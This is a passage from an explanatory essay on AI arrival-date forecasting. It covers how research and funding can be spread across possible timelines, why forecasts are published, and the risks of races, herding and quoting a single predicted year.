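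Some existing plans have this flexible form. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* considers futures in which making AI safe is easy, moderately hard or nearly impossible. Convergence Analysis describes how Anthropic divides its research between making systems safer and finding out how safe they are. If making AI safe is nearly impossible, the first kind of research fails, but the second can supply the evidence needed to persuade others to stop developing it. Work aimed at early dates can also keep some of its value if AI comes late, because it trains researchers who can move to other problems.

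A single project can focus on some dates if other people cover the rest. Ord recommends that individuals specialise in the period where they can do most, and that funders and governments make sure somebody is working on each period. He thinks governments still do too little about early dates. He also thinks people who already work on AI risk may be doing too little about late ones, though he admits he cannot see all their work.

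### Publishing a forecast

People can divide the work in this way only if they know what others expect and are doing, which is a strong reason to publish forecasts. ARIA's decision shows the benefit, since the public funder redirected £18 million partly because of measurements METR had published. Publication also lets critics find mistakes, as titotal did with the model behind *AI 2027*.

AI companies have information that outside forecasters lack. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development, up from none in February. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), the company wanted to narrow the gap between what AI developers know and what the public knows, and asked its rivals to report similar figures using a public method. Figures that each company defines for itself would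 be much less useful, because nobody could compare them.

Publication may also encourage a race. Ord warns that if AI begins to speed up its own development, the first company to reach that point could gain a lead worth many years of ordinary progress. A report that this point is close gives rivals a reason to hurry, but also gives regulators a reason to step in. The events of September 2026 do not show which effect is stronger. Several company leaders called for a slowdown, but this was after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning and before the company released its figures. The delay Anthropic later announced shows how restraint can set a company back against its rivals, since Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

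Forecasters and funders who read one another's dates may also herd, copying a common view instead of judging for themselves. In the comments on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster says that considering other people's views made their distribution slightly wider and its median later, which is a mild and sensible adjustment. The two sides in the 2022 tournament hardly moved towards each other in months of argument. Herding is more likely in funding, because so few funders supply the money. If Coefficient Giving misjudged the date, more than $1 billion a year could go to projects suited to the wrong decade, and smaller organisations that depend on it would have to follow.

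How a forecaster presents a date affects the harm it can do. Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. By his own estimate, anyone who quoted 2028 as his prediction had a 73% chance of making him look wrong. Ord fears that when such a year passes quietly, the public will dismiss everyone who warned about AI, leaving them without influence when the technology does arrive. The probabilities by presidential term (28%, 35%, 13%, and 24% for all later terms) fit in one sentence and give a minister a basis for planning without singling out a year.
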